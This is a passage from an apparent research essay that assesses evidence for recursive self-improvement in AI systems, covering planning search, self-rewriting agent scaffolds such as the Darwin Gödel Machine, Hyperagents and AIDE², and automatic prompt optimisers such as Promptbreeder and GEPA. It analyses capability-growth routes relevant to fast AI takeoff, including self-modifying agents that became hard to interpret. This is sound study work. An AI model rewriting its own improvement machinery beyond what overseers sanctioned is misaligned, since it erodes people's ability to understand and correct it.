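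The training also removed most of the benefit of search. Merging 1,000 plans shortened the original network's average Blocksworld plan by 2.7 steps, but the trained network's by only 0.05. Gieselmann and colleagues also note that the loop can reach the shortest plan only if the network sometimes proposes the necessary moves.

*Efficient Test-time Inference for Generative Planning Models with OCL Search* (Gieselmann, Samson and colleagues, 2026) compared a related system, OCLGen, with the kind of tree search AlphaGo Zero uses. Both used the same trained networks and had ten minutes per problem. On problems with a known shortest plan, OCLGen found a shortest plan 87.3% of the time, compared with 49.8% for the tree search.

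Tree search starts every pass from the beginning, so it rarely examines decisions late in a long plan. OCLGen keeps a separate list of unexplored positions for each depth and visits all depths evenly. On Blocksworld, this change alone raised the number of shortest plans from 366 to 528 out of 630. Average plan length improved less, with OCLGen's plans about 20% shorter than tree search's on Blocksworld and only 2% shorter on delivery problems. People designed OCLGen, so these results are evidence of how much a better algorithm helps a fixed model, but not evidence that a model could find one.

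In *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025), a language model wrote a planner's heuristic, a quick estimate of how many steps remain that the planner uses to decide where to look next. For each of eight kinds of puzzle, Corrêa and colleagues asked a model for 25 heuristics in the form of short programs, tried them on practice problems and kept the best. The planner checked every move, so a bad heuristic could waste time but could not produce an invalid plan.

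The planner solved 373 of 720 test problems with heuristics from the model DeepSeek R1, and 243 with a standard heuristic. A much faster planner solved 324 with the best of six general-purpose heuristics. The study's model calls cost about $7 in total. *Successor-Generator Planning with LLM-generated Heuristics* (2025) reports that heuristics written by a model also matched leading planners in many cases on problems involving quantities.

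The gains were very uneven. In one puzzle, an agent collects spanners along a corridor and can never turn back, so the puzzle becomes unsolvable if it walks past a spanner it needs. Each general-purpose heuristic solved 30 of 90 such problems, while the heuristic R1 wrote solved 70. R1's heuristic adds a large penalty when a nut has no spanner left, which probably steers the search away from dead ends. But on a floor-painting puzzle, R1's heuristic solved only four problems, while the standard heuristic solved ten. A small model trained to imitate R1 wrote heuristics that did worse overall than the standard one.

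Corrêa and colleagues never showed the model its results or asked it to improve on them. The model designed a better planner once, and they did not use that planner to design another.

### When a better algorithm could bring a jump

A better algorithm could bring a jump if it made an impossibly large search manageable. For example, a planner that is sure of the right move at some steps needs to branch only at the others. The OCLGen paper gives a formula for this saving. If there are b options and the planner is confident at a fraction γ (gamma) of the steps, the average number of options it follows is:

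b̃ = (1 − γ)b + γ

With ten options at each step, the number of positions it must explore to look 20 steps ahead is:

| Share of steps where the planner is confident | Options followed per step | Positions explored |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 110,000,000,000,000,000,000 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 | 780,000,000,000,000 |
| 0.8 | 2.8 | 1,400,000,000 |
| 0.9 | 1.9 | 790,000 |

Going from 0.8 to 0.9 cuts the work by a factor of about 1,700. A computer that explores a million positions an hour would finish in under an hour instead of eight weeks. If the work needed for planning had been halving every year, an overnight gain of this size would equal nearly 11 years of progress, just above AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity. It is also far more than the factor of two to ten that Christiano expected from new ways of using large models. *P₂B* implies that a capable planner would have reason to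 look for such a method.

This saving requires the planner's confidence to be justified. If the only good plan starts with an option the planner skipped, it will miss that plan. The search also remains exponential, so looking ten steps further would still multiply the work by about 600. Where confidence comes from a trained network, as in OCLGen, it may well improve gradually with training. A sudden improvement would be more likely if someone found a general rule for discarding bad options, as R1 seems to have done for the spanner puzzle.

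A better search cannot make up for a poor model of the world. If a planner predicts each step correctly 95% of the time and errors are independent, it is right about all of the next 20 steps only 36% of the time. Faster search would then mostly examine futures that will never happen. A planner that did not know about the crystals in Minecraft could search thoroughly for ways to attack the dragon, but every plan it produced would fail. The Go, Hex and classical planning programs all had exact rules, so their results don't show how much search would help where the agent has to guess what its actions will do.

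Search also needs a reliable way to score outcomes. Suppose 1% of a model's answers are right, and a checker accepts every right answer but also 2% of the wrong ones. Only about a third of the accepted answers will be right, however many the model writes. A search that always picks the top score can do even worse, because more attempts make it more likely to find a wrong answer that scores highly. Hariri and colleagues describe this as a documented failure, in which results first improve with more attempts and then decline. *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from a simple mathematical model, in which extra test-time computation beats extra training when the scorer is good and the task is easy enough, but the advantage shrinks as tasks get harder.

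A model can sometimes check its own plans. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro, a 2024 model, test each step of its plans against the written rules and try again when it found a fault. Its success rate on small Blocksworld problems rose from 49.8% to 89.3% without outside help. On a harder set of delivery problems, it rose only from 18.9% to 32.8%. A business plan has no complete list of rules to check against, and its results may take a year to arrive. Until then, more search mainly produces more plans that look good to the model.

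## Systems that redesign their own methods of improvement

Corrêa and colleagues stopped after one round of design. Other groups have built systems meant to use each improved version to design the next. It is easy to misjudge how far these systems get, because the terms used to describe them are loose. Chen surveyed 1,250 papers on AI systems that take part in their own improvement and found that terms such as "self-refine" and "self-evolve" cover fundamentally different ambitions. As with the Refiner in the Pokémon experiments, the question is whether the part that gets better is also the part that makes the improvements.

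### EURISKO and the Gödel machine

Around 1980, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote EURISKO, a program whose heuristics (rules of thumb for solving problems) could change other heuristics. Ren and colleagues explain that an earlier program of Lenat's had used heuristics to propose and judge mathematical concepts. EURISKO stored its heuristics as pieces of code that it could alter and test, so a better heuristic could help it find the next one.

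EURISKO couldn't reliably tell a promising new heuristic from a useless one, so the user read the output and removed the unproductive rules. The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber made this criticism in 1987. It is a serious one because a loop that needs a person in every round can't run much faster than that person reads.

Schmidhuber's later design, the Gödel machine, replaces the human judge with mathematical proof. *2006: Celebrating 75 years of AI* (2007) says the machine's initial software includes a utility function, which measures how good any outcome is, and axioms about the machine's hardware, code and surroundings. A proof searcher systematically tests candidate rewrites of the code, each paired with a candidate proof. When it finds a valid proof that a rewrite will increase utility, the machine applies that rewrite.

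A Gödel machine can change almost any part of itself. According to the original paper, *Goedel Machines*, it can alter its axioms or delete its proof searcher, and it can even adopt a new utility function if the new one is provably better by the standards of the old. No rewrite can do harm if the axioms are true.

Proofs are hard to find because the number of candidates multiplies with every extra step, as it does for plans. *Bounded Recursive Self-Improvement* (2013) notes that nobody had yet built a Gödel machine, and proposes judging each change by its observed effects. Most useful changes to an AI agent are also hard to prove beneficial because their effects can depend on the agent's setup. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool for running software tests, which seems clearly useful to a coding agent but may suit one setup and confuse the agent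 in another. A proof would have to cover how a network with billions of weights responds to new tasks.

### A program improver applied to itself

STOP, short for "self-taught optimizer", gives up proof and measures results. Zelikman and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It begins with an improver, I, a short program that takes another program, s, and a scoring function, u. The improver asks a language model for better versions of s and returns the best one:

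s′ = I(u, s)

An improver is also a program, so it can be its own input. It only needs a score for improvers, and STOP uses the average score of the programs that an improver produces on a set of tasks. If û stands for this score, one round of self-improvement is:

Iₜ₊₁ = Iₜ(û, Iₜ)

Iₜ appears twice on the right because the improver both makes the edits and is the program being edited. This is about as pure as an improvement loop can be with fixed weights. Zelikman and colleagues found that over the first few rounds the improver got better with GPT-4 but worse with the weaker GPT-3.5. A weak model's bad edit does more harm here because the damaged improver then makes the next edit.

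The choice of tasks also matters because, as Zhang and colleagues point out, the tasks that determine an improver's score don't always require the skills it needs to improve itself. An improver could become very good at tuning small optimisation programs without learning anything about rewriting an improver.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Zhang and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by making the two skills the same. Their system, the Darwin Gödel Machine, improves an agent that writes software, and the agent is itself software. It repeats five steps:

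1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of agents. At the start, the archive holds a single agent.
2. A language model reads the parent's code and the record of one of its attempts at a task, then proposes one general improvement, worded as a request to a programmer.
3. The parent carries out this request on its own code, which produces a child.
4. The system tests the child on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
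5. If the child works and can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

The researchers ran this for 80 rounds without changing the models. On SWE-bench Verified, the set of real software problems also used to test ReasoningBank, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in languages such as C++, Rust and Python, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

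The changes behind these gains were sensible and fairly ordinary. The first agent could only view or replace a whole file, while later agents could view selected lines and replace a particular piece of text. Later agents also made several attempts at a task and called the model again to choose among them, so part of the rise may come from using more computation on each task.

The Darwin Gödel Machine's first agent was also deliberately simple, with two tools and a short prompt, which left many known improvements to find. A run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. The final agent performed about as well as the best open-source agent whose results the benchmark's maintainers had reproduced, but it was still behind the best closed systems.

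Two comparison runs are more informative about recursion. In the first, the original agent made every modification, however good its descendants had become. Scores rose at first but soon levelled off, well below those of the full system. This is good evidence that the improved agents were better at improving agents than the original was. In the second, each new agent replaced the last and there was no archive. That version made very little progress on SWE-bench, because one bad modification held back every agent that came after it. In the full run, two of the best agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents.

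### Choosing which agent to build on

People wrote the rule for choosing parents, and the agents could not change it. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, a later paper with the same first author, write out a similar rule. Each agent gets a weight:

w = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−10(α − m))) × 1 ÷ (1 + n)

Here α is the agent's score, m is the average of the three best scores in the archive, and n is the number of working children the agent already has. The system chooses each agent with a probability equal to its share of the total weight. Suppose the three best scores are 0.50, 0.45 and 0.40. An agent that scores 0.50 and has four children gets a weight of about 0.12, while one that scores 0.30 and has none gets about 0.18. The system is therefore about one and a half times as likely to build on the weaker agent as on the stronger one.

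An agent with a high score won't necessarily produce good descendants. It may do well because of special cases that make its code hard to change, while an agent with a lower score but cleaner code could be a better starting point. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (2025), from Wang and colleagues, addresses this problem. As Zhou explains, it rates an agent by its whole clade, a term from biology for an ancestor and all its descendants.

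To choose where to expand, the system represents its uncertainty about each clade's success rate as a probability distribution, draws a random value from each, and picks the clade with the highest value. If agents in one clade have solved 45 of 100 tasks and agents in another have solved 3 of 10, the system picks the second clade about one time in five, because ten results are too few to rule out that its true success rate is higher.

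Wang and colleagues also proved, under certain assumptions, that a system that knew the true long-run value of each clade could imitate a Gödel machine. In practice, a system has to estimate that value from a limited number of descendants. Their rule judges each agent by a better measure than its present score, but it is still a rule that people designed.

### Hyperagents: an improver that can be rewritten

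The Darwin Gödel Machine relies on coding being both the task its agents perform and the way they improve themselves. Getting better at writing poetry would not make an agent better at editing its own code. The agents also cannot change the step that proposes improvements, and its wording is specific to coding. *Hyperagents* removes both restrictions, at least in principle.

A hyperagent is a single program with two parts. The task agent does the work, such as reviewing a paper, and the meta agent modifies hyperagents. Because both parts belong to the same program, the meta agent can also rewrite the code it will use for later modifications.

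Both agents started very simple. The task agent made one call to a language model. The meta agent had a command line, a file editor and access to earlier agents' results, and its main instruction was to modify any part of the code. It could change prompts, memory, tools, error handling and the number of calls to the model. The model's weights, the tasks, the scoring, the number of rounds and (in the main experiments) the choice of parents stayed fixed.

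Zhang and colleagues ran each method five times and report the median. On Polyglot, hyperagents improved from 8.4% to 26.7%, about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine had, although nobody had designed them for coding. The more interesting runs lasted 100 rounds and combined two other tasks.

The first job was to predict whether a machine-learning conference had accepted or rejected a paper. The second was to write reward functions, formulas that score a simulated four-legged robot's behaviour while it learns. The agents practised on rewards for walking, and in the final test they had to write a reward that would get the robot's body as high as possible. This table gives the median test scores.

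| Method | Paper review | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, with the first meta agent making every change | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine as designed for coding | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine after people adapted it to these jobs | 0.590 | 0.348 |

On the robot task, hyperagents nearly always produced rewards that made the robot jump, while the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine often produced rewards that only made it stand tall. But the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant on either task. There is stronger evidence that an editable meta agent did far better than a fixed one.

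The first agent scored zero on paper review because it gave its answers in the wrong format, and the scoring program rejected all of them. Bad judgment can't explain the zero, since flipping a coin for each paper would get about half the decisions right. Much of the rise from 0.0 to 0.710 therefore came from discovering how to submit an answer. A fairer comparison is with a reviewer that people had designed earlier, which scored 0.630.

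### What the meta agents invented

Some of the hyperagents built tools to help them improve. One wrote a performance tracker that recorded every generation's score and compared the average of the latest five scores with the average of the five before them. This let the meta agent check whether its recent changes were helping, which a single noisy score might not show.

Another invention was a persistent memory, which held explanations and plans as well as scores. In one run, the meta agent recorded that the 55th generation judged papers most accurately, at 63%, but accepted only a quarter of them. The 64th was a little less accurate but much better balanced, and the meta agent suggested combining the two. A later change overcorrected, and the agent accepted 94% of papers while its accuracy fell to 52%. The meta agent recorded this mistake and then set explicit criteria for rejection.

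Nobody had told the system to keep such notes. The notebook was also for the improver's own use, whereas most agents with external memory take notes about their tasks. If notes about improvement also help a system improve in other fields, they could be an important part of a self-improvement loop.

### Moving the improver to a new field

To test this, Zhang and colleagues needed to measure skill at improving separately from skill at the task. Their measure, improvement@k, gives a meta agent k attempts to produce a better task agent:

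improvement@k = test score of the best new task agent − test score of the starting task agent

The system picks the best new agent by its performance on a separate set of tasks, so the test results cannot influence the choice. Because the meta agent stays frozen throughout, the result reflects the skill it already had.

The researchers chose the hyperagents whose descendants had improved most in the paper and robot runs, and gave them 50 rounds on a new task, grading solutions to mathematics olympiad problems. They also transferred the task agent and the meta agent separately to find out which part mattered.

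| What the researchers moved | Median gain after 50 rounds | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0 | 0.0 to 0.130 |
| Task agent only | 0.100 | 0.0 to 0.560 |
| Meta agent only | 0.620 | 0.550 to 0.660 |
| Both | 0.630 | 0.540 to 0.630 |

Nearly all the benefit came from the meta agent. Agents from the adapted Darwin Gödel Machine gained 0.0 in the same test. So the hyperagents had become better at improving agents in a way that was not specific to papers or robots. This is the clearest evidence so far that a scaffold can get better at improving scaffolds.

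The size of the improvement is harder to judge, because the starting score of 0.0 was again a formatting failure. There were only four possible marks, so even random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.25. The wide interval for transferring the task agent alone suggests that at least one of those runs reached roughly 0.56 with the original meta agent. Perhaps some runs fixed the format, and the model's existing ability then produced most of their gain, while the others never fixed it. If so, the transferred meta agent's main skill was noticing what was wrong in the failed results. That skill is useful, but a gain of 0.63 greatly exaggerates its value for an agent that already works.

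Another experiment gives a better idea of that value. Zhang and colleagues combined a transferred meta agent with ProofAutoGrader, a grader that people had designed for this benchmark. After 200 rounds, accuracy on the full benchmark rose from 56.1% to 60.1%. This is a respectable improvement on an expert design, but far from a jump in capability.

They also let the transferred hyperagents keep rewriting themselves for 200 rounds in the new field. The best agents reached a median of 0.640, compared with 0.610 for hyperagents that started from scratch, a difference that was not statistically significant. The frozen meta agent had already reached 0.630 in 50 rounds. Experience in other fields gave hyperagents a head start, but four times as many rounds and the freedom to keep changing their method of improvement added only 0.010 to the final score. Zhang and colleagues suggest that gains are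 harder to make at higher scores, which may well be part of the reason. They state that their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement.

Researchers have also begun to let hyperagents change the rule for choosing parent agents. In preliminary runs, the system started to rediscover known search strategies. No one yet knows whether such a system can reliably find a rule that beats the best human designs.

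### Eight days against two years

The company Weco has applied similar ideas to an agent that does AI research. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AIDE², a system with two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent tries to improve a given program, for instance by training a more accurate model. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the first agent's code. The system scores each new version on a fixed set of research tasks and keeps it only if it beats the best version so far.

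This design prevents some easy ways to get a false gain. Each version gets the same amount of money per task for model calls and running programs, so it cannot score higher by spending more. The agent sees one score while it works, but the outer loop uses a different score to evaluate it, based on data the agent never sees.

In an eight-day run, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites and the system accepted seven. The average score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's production agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. The final version also matched or beat the production agent on four other benchmarks.

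The seven rewrites changed all three parts of the scaffold that could produce a sudden gain in capability. The first version always built on its best solution so far. The final version chose among five styles of solution, from conservative to aggressive, using a formula that favours both styles that have scored well and styles it has tried less often, much as AlphaGo Zero's search does. Every five steps, it took its best solution and continued it in a different style.

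Its memory changed as well. The first version put the full history of its attempts into most prompts, while the final version used a short summary. If at least 15% of attempts had crashed, the prompt also included as many as three recurring error messages. On two of the outside benchmarks, the change cut prompts to about one-fiftieth of their length, which left money for more attempts. The system also added a standing instruction to prefer general solutions, because the final score would be based on hidden data.

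Some of the new code did nothing. One rule was supposed to stop the agent from choosing a solution that had scored well by luck, but Srikanth and colleagues replayed the test runs and found that it had never changed a choice. Useless code can remain as long as it doesn't lower the score. They also warn that the agents have become hard to interpret.

The result was less independent of people than "eight days against two years" suggests, because the two years of human work also went into the eight-day run. The system started with a simplified version of Weco's earlier research agent. More importantly, the outer agent that wrote all 99 proposals was the production agent, running on a stronger model than the one inside the inner agent. The run does show that a good research agent can do in about a week some of the scaffold tuning that would otherwise take engineers much longer.

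It also means that the main run was not recursive in the way STOP is. If A stands for the production agent, aₖ for the best research agent after k proposals and g for the score, each proposal has the form:

proposal = A(aₖ, g)

The research agent aₖ improves, but A does all the rewriting and never changes. The improved agents contributed to their successors only as code for A to edit.

Srikanth and colleagues recognised this and ran what they call an ignition test. In three new runs of 50 steps, they put the best agent from the first 50 steps in charge of the outer loop. In three other runs, the production agent stayed in charge. Both groups started with the same research agent to improve. The self-made agent finished with an average score of 0.780 and the production agent with 0.782. The self-made agent got close to its final score after about 20 steps, compared with about 40 for the production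 agent, but the runs varied too much for this difference to mean much. Srikanth and colleagues call the test inconclusive.

Noise is a problem in the main run too. The seven accepted rewrites raised the score by an average of about 0.011, while differences of 0.004 to 0.007 were small compared with the variation between repeated runs. A lucky score can therefore make a useless rewrite the standard that every later proposal builds on. The system accepted only two rewrites in one further run and four in another.

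### AlphaEvolve and its own underlying model

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) sped up the training of Gemini, the family of models it runs on. The models propose changes to a program, an automatic test scores each version, and the best versions become the starting points for further changes. One of the programs it worked on was a routine used in training Gemini to multiply large tables of numbers. AlphaEvolve made the routine 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by about 1%.

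AlphaEvolve helped to produce the next version of Gemini, the model it runs on. That version could then find further savings, but this feedback loop works only through new weights, so it falls outside the three routes. Each cycle takes as long as training a new model, and a 1% saving would shorten a 100-day training run by one day. AlphaEvolve's own method of searching for improvements did not change.

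### Which part did the next round of improving

| System | What got better | What stayed fixed | Did the improved part do the next round? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Heuristics, including those that change heuristics | The underlying program | Yes, but the user removed the bad results |
| Gödel machine | In theory, any part of its software | Nothing permanently, though every change needs a proof | Yes, in theory |
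| STOP | The program that improves programs | Weights, tasks and scoring | Yes |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | A coding agent's tools and working methods | Weights, tests, the step that proposes changes and the choice of parents | Yes, for carrying out the changes |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | A coding agent's own code | A rule that chooses parents by their descendants' success | Yes, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine |
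| Hyperagents | Both the task agent and the meta agent | Weights, tasks, scoring and, in the main runs, the choice of parents | Yes, including the decision about what to change |
| AIDE² | A research agent's search, memory and prompts | Weights, scoring and the outer agent | No in the main run; yes in the ignition test, with no clear benefit |
| AlphaEvolve | A routine for training Gemini | AlphaEvolve's own search method | Only if a later Gemini takes over the work |

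A "yes" in the last column means only that a loop exists. For example, STOP with GPT-3.5 had a fully closed loop, but its changes to itself made it perform worse.

### What it would take to show real recursion

A convincing experiment would have to show that an improver gets better because improved versions of it built the later ones. Researchers could start two series of runs with the same system, model and budget. In one series, each new improver would build the next. In the other, the original improver would build every version. After 10, 20, 40 and 80 rounds, they would freeze the latest improver from each series and measure its improvement@50 in fields that neither series had worked in. Each improver would have to start from task agents that already worked properly, so that fixing the format of an answer could not count as a large gain.

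If both series produced equally good improvers, the search would be finding better code, but self-improvement would be adding nothing. With real recursion, the self-building series would produce better improvers than the other series, and its lead should grow with the number of rounds if each gain helps produce the next.

Each existing experiment covers only part of this. The Darwin Gödel Machine's comparison had the right two series, but scored the agents on coding and did not hold their spending equal. *Hyperagents* measured skill at improving in a new field, but started from agents whose answers did not count. The ignition test fixed the budget for each task, but compared a self-made improver with a much more mature human-built one, using only three runs of each.

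Three runs are far too few. To detect a real difference four times out of five at the usual level of significance, each series needs roughly this many independent runs:

16 × (spread between runs ÷ difference between the series)²

If the two series differ by as much as a single run typically differs from the average for its system, the comparison needs 16 runs of each. If they differ by half as much, it needs 64 of each, or 128 in total. At AIDE²'s pace, a 50-step run takes about four days, so 128 runs would take over 500 days one after another, though many could run at once. Srikanth and colleagues said they stopped at three because of cost.

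## Prompts that a model writes for itself

The best precedent for a sudden gain from a prompt is the short sentence "Let's think step by step". In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested it on text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3. Without the sentence, the model correctly answered 17.7% of the arithmetic word problems in a set called MultiArith. When the researchers began its answer with the sentence, it got 78.7% right. On GSM8K, a harder set of school math problems, the sentence raised the model's score from 10.4% to 40.7%.

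The sentence made the model write out its working, and the model then gave its final answer in response to a second prompt. Writing out the steps let the network do extra calculation that its weights could already support.

Some of the apparent gains came only from the prompt's format. On StrategyQA, a test of everyday knowledge, the score rose from 12.7% to 54.8%, but a plain prompt beginning "The answer is" reached 54.3% without any reasoning. On MultiArith the plain prompt reached only 22.7%, so nearly all of that gain came from the reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, which involves little calculation, the step-by-step sentence lowered the score from 68.8% to 64.6%.

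Whether this was a jump depends on the measure. For one fixed model and an ordinary prompt, the gain was very large, and the sentence made a known ability much easier to use. But the best GSM8K scores at the time came from other methods. According to Kojima and colleagues' comparison, GPT-3 had already scored 55% with extra training and a second model to check its answers. PaLM, a larger Google model, scored 56.9% with worked examples in its prompt.

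Asking a model to think step by step also lost most of its value within three years, because developers began to train models to reason this way without being asked. In *Prompting Science Report 2*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that it gave reasoning models only marginal gains and took 20% to 80% longer. Other models improved modestly on average, but their answers became more variable.

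### How a model searches for a prompt

A model can look for such sentences itself. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a compact version of the usual loop:

1. Test the current prompt on a set of training questions and collect the wrong answers.
2. Show a model the prompt and these failures, and ask it for several revised prompts.
3. Test the revisions on a separate validation set and keep the best.
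4. After three rounds, test the final prompt on questions that played no part in the search.

The last step matters because the winning prompt's score is usually partly due to luck. In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, Mitra and Mahmud (2026) found an average gain of 7.9 percentage points on validation questions but 5.2 on held-out tests. They also tracked individual questions, since a revised prompt can fix some wrong answers and spoil some correct ones. Showing the optimiser these changes made its revisions less disruptive but no more accurate. GPT-5 wrote the prompts in this study and two weaker models used them, so no model improved itself.

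An early method called APE asked a model to infer an instruction from examples of questions and answers. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) reports that APE improved on "Let's think step by step" with a prompt that began "Let's work this out in a step by step way". The new prompt raised the score of text-davinci-002 from 78.7% to 82.0% on MultiArith and from 40.7% to 43.0% on GSM8K. These gains were small compared with the 61 points that the original, human-written sentence had added on MultiArith. APE's prompts stopped improving after about three rounds of selection.

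OPRO followed in 2023 and used one elaborate, fixed instruction to produce new prompts. The best-known of these prompts was "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step."

### Evolving the instructions for change

Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, tried to avoid APE's plateau by letting the instructions for changing prompts evolve as well. Promptbreeder keeps a population of 50 units. Each contains two task prompts, which the model uses one after the other to solve a problem, and a mutation prompt, which says how to alter them. If P is a task prompt, M a mutation prompt and + joins two pieces of text, a new task prompt is:

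P′ = LLM(M + P)

Mutation prompts change in the same way, under a higher instruction H:

M′ = LLM(H + M)

H is a request to summarise and improve the instruction that follows. In each contest, Promptbreeder scores two units on a random batch of 100 training questions and overwrites the loser with an altered copy of the winner. A mutation prompt survives only if the task prompts it produces score well. A run lasts 20 to 30 generations.

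Keeping the prompts varied was a constant problem. In one kind of mutation, the model received a list of prompts ordered from worst to best and had to continue it, but it tended to copy the last entry. Fernando and colleagues got more varied suggestions by telling it, falsely, that the list ran from best to worst.

With Google's PaLM 2-L, Promptbreeder scored 83.9% on GSM8K, compared with 80.2% for OPRO and 77.9% for APE. The winning prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". On a hate speech recognition task, two long evolved prompts scored 89%, compared with 80% for a simple human-written prompt.

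Removing any of the self-referential parts made results worse in nearly every case, so revising the instructions for changing prompts does help. The largest benefit, however, came from rewording the task at the start. The recursion also stops at H, which never changes. Fernando and colleagues acknowledge that the system adapts only the content of the prompts, not the procedure that uses them.

### Learning from a written account of failure

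In their survey, Ren and colleagues separate prompt optimisers that learn from a bare score from those that also use written criticism. GEPA is a leading example of the second approach. It improves systems that may call a model several times, each time with its own prompt:

1. GEPA picks a parent from its pool of candidate systems.
2. It runs the parent on three training tasks and records the reasoning, the tool calls, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message.
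3. A model reads this record, works out what went wrong and rewrites one of the prompts.
4. GEPA runs the new version on the same three tasks. If the score improves, it tests the version on the whole validation set and adds it to the pool.
5. When the budget runs out, it returns the candidate with the best average.

GEPA chooses a parent based on results on individual tasks, not just the average. Suppose one prompt solves 70% of the tasks and another solves 60%, including several about dates that the first one gets wrong. GEPA keeps both, and the probability of picking each one depends on how many tasks it has the best score on. In tests on four benchmarks, this rule produced an average gain of 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always building on the best prompt. The Darwin Gödel Machine needed its archive for a similar reason.

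*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared the method with reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights. On six benchmarks, the small model Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2% at the start, 48.9% after reinforcement learning and 54.9% with GEPA's prompts. GEPA used about 3,900 attempts per benchmark on average, compared with 24,000 for reinforcement learning. GEPA learns more from each attempt because it uses error messages, which can identify the step that failed, while reinforcement learning uses only a score for how well the attempt went.

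Reinforcement learning still scored higher on the competition mathematics benchmark, at 38% versus 32%. Agrawal and colleagues note that other recent projects train on up to hundreds of thousands of attempts. Their result shows that writing instructions is an efficient way to learn from a few thousand attempts, but it doesn't show which method would do better with far more.

GPT-4.1 Mini rose from 53.0% to 65.2% on the same six benchmarks, and GEPA's part of the experiment cost $86. The largest gain, from 38% to 69%, was on HotpotQA, where the system has to combine facts from several documents. The original prompt for the second search only named the input and output fields. The new prompt included an instruction to look for what the first search had missed. For example, if the first search found the population of a parish and the question was about the whole island group, the next query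 should name the island group.

### One prompt over three rounds

Agrawal and colleagues print successive prompts from one run. The task is to rewrite a user's private request so that an outside model can answer it without learning anything private. The score rewards both the usefulness of the rewritten request and privacy.

Suppose a user writes: "Draft a letter to my landlord, Maria Keller of 14 Elm Street, asking for my deposit back by 3 June." A good rewrite would ask for a polite letter requesting the return of a deposit by a given date. The prompt developed as follows:

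| Version | What the prompt told the model | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | One sentence asking for a request that protects privacy | 82.26 | |
| Round 1 | Generalise names, places, dates and web addresses, and keep the underlying task clear | 90.99 | 8.73 |
| Round 2 | Summarise the user's own text instead of passing it on, replace course codes with general descriptions, and say when a character is fictional | 94.44 | 3.45 |
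| Round 3 | Remove client names and internal details completely, and describe times and places only loosely | 94.67 | 0.23 |

The first revision handled the landlord's name and address and removed 49% of the gap to a perfect score. The second dealt with rarer cases that had come up in failures and removed 38% of the remaining gap. The third mostly tightened existing rules and removed 4% of what was then left, a gain of 0.23 points that could easily be chance with 111 validation examples. A later version from the same run scored higher, so the search had not quite finished.

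The model could surely identify names and addresses as private from the start, but it lacked a precise description of the job. Much of what people call prompt improvement probably consists of supplying such a description, and the gains end once the description is complete.

### How rewriting can erase what a prompt has learned

GEPA's prompts are fairly compact, which Agrawal and colleagues count as an advantage. In *Agentic Context Engineering*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) see a danger in compactness, arguing that an agent often needs many specific details and that repeated summarising drops them. (They are a different group from the Zhang and Hu behind the Darwin Gödel Machine.)

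Their clearest evidence comes from the Dynamic Cheatsheet, a set of notes that a model rewrites as it works. They ran it on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated email, files and other apps. After 60 steps the sheet held 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. At the next step the model condensed the whole sheet to 122 tokens. That single rewrite lowered accuracy to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent had scored without any notes.

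Their own method, ACE, never asks a model to rewrite the whole document. It keeps a "playbook" of short separate entries, each with an identifier and a count of how often it helped or misled. One model fills three roles:

1. As the Generator, it attempts a task and marks which entries were useful or harmful.
2. As the Reflector, it studies the attempt and draws lessons from it, with up to five passes to refine them.
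3. As the Curator, it turns the lessons into a few new entries.

An ordinary program then adds the entries to the playbook, updates the counts and removes near-duplicates. A bad update can add a misleading line, but it can't delete hundreds of good ones.

ACE raised DeepSeek-V3.1's average AppWorld score from 42.4% to 59.4%, while GEPA raised it to 46.4%. ACE still reached 57.2% without the right answers, since code that crashes gives useful feedback on its own. But the version of ACE that learned during the test without answers lowered accuracy from 70.7% to 67.3% on a task of labelling items in financial reports, where a wrong label produces no error message.

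Zhang and colleagues also made the Reflector give harmful advice on the financial task. Accuracy fell to 66.7% when it did so at every step, but was 76.1%, still well above the starting point, when it did so at every fifth step. ACE can thus tolerate some bad lessons as long as most lessons are sound.

Hu (2026), in *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents*, found no consistent benefit from ACE on Toolathlon, a harder and more varied set of tasks. Hu then examined 74 tasks, chosen because agents often failed them. All 74 had some problem in the benchmark itself, and only 35 also showed a real mistake by the agent. Such problems may be much less common in the benchmark as a whole. But an agent that looks for its own mistake in a failed attempt will sometimes write a rule to fix something that wasn't wrong.

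### No method wins everywhere

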